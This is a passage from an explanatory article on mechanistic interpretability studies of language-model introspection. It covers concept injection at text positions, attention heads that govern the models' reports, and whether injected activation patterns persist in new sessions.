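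In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept into the activations at one of ten positions in a fixed text. Three smaller models had to name the position or answer "none", so the test didn't rely on a yes-or-no answer. Averaged over different ways of labelling the positions, the models named the right one in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These rates don't apply to concepts in general, because the researchers had selected concepts that worked well. Llama 3.1 8B also often named a position when there was no injection. With shuffled digits as labels, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

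Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The first group mainly controls whether the model reports a position, and the second mainly controls which position it names. They took the first group's values from a run with an injection at one position and the second group's values from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the second group's run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the first group's run in 3% to 5%.

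A general tendency to say yes can't produce this pattern, because changing the trace left by the injection changes the models' answers. But Rubin and colleagues found that such a trace exists even in untrained networks, which makes the ability look fairly narrow. A model can learn to report where a disturbance occurred without being able to explain its reasoning or describe a mood.

The same methods could test the explanation of the anxiety experiment. If trauma stories produce a pattern of activations that neutral stories do not, adding that pattern without a story should raise the anxiety scores, and removing it while the story stays in the context should lower them. A pattern that only makes the model choose high numbers would pass this test too, so researchers would also need to check whether it changes other behaviour.

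### Repeating the measurement after a fresh start

All these methods can show that a state exists during a conversation, but they don't measure how long it lasts. An injected pattern affects only the computation the researcher adds it to and any later computation that uses the results. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, its effect carried over from one turn to the next in the key-value cache. The effect would be absent from a new conversation, and it would disappear even within the same conversation if the researcher rebuilt the cache from the same text without the injection.

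Based on Lampinen and colleagues' measurements in an empty context, the margin for questions about chakras should be positive again in a new conversation, so the reversal is no reason to expect false answers about chakras there.

Macar and colleagues also produced a lasting change. They trained a single pattern that the model adds to its own activations every time it runs. Because the pattern is stored with the weights, it would still be active after a fresh start, unlike an ordinary injection. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not included in the training, with no false positives.

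To find out which kind of change a conversation has produced, a researcher has to repeat the measurement in new sessions, with control conversations as in any test for carry-over. The probe also has to measure the same thing in those sessions, or its score could change for that reason alone. Usually only the company behind a commercial chatbot can do this, because outsiders can't read the model's activations.
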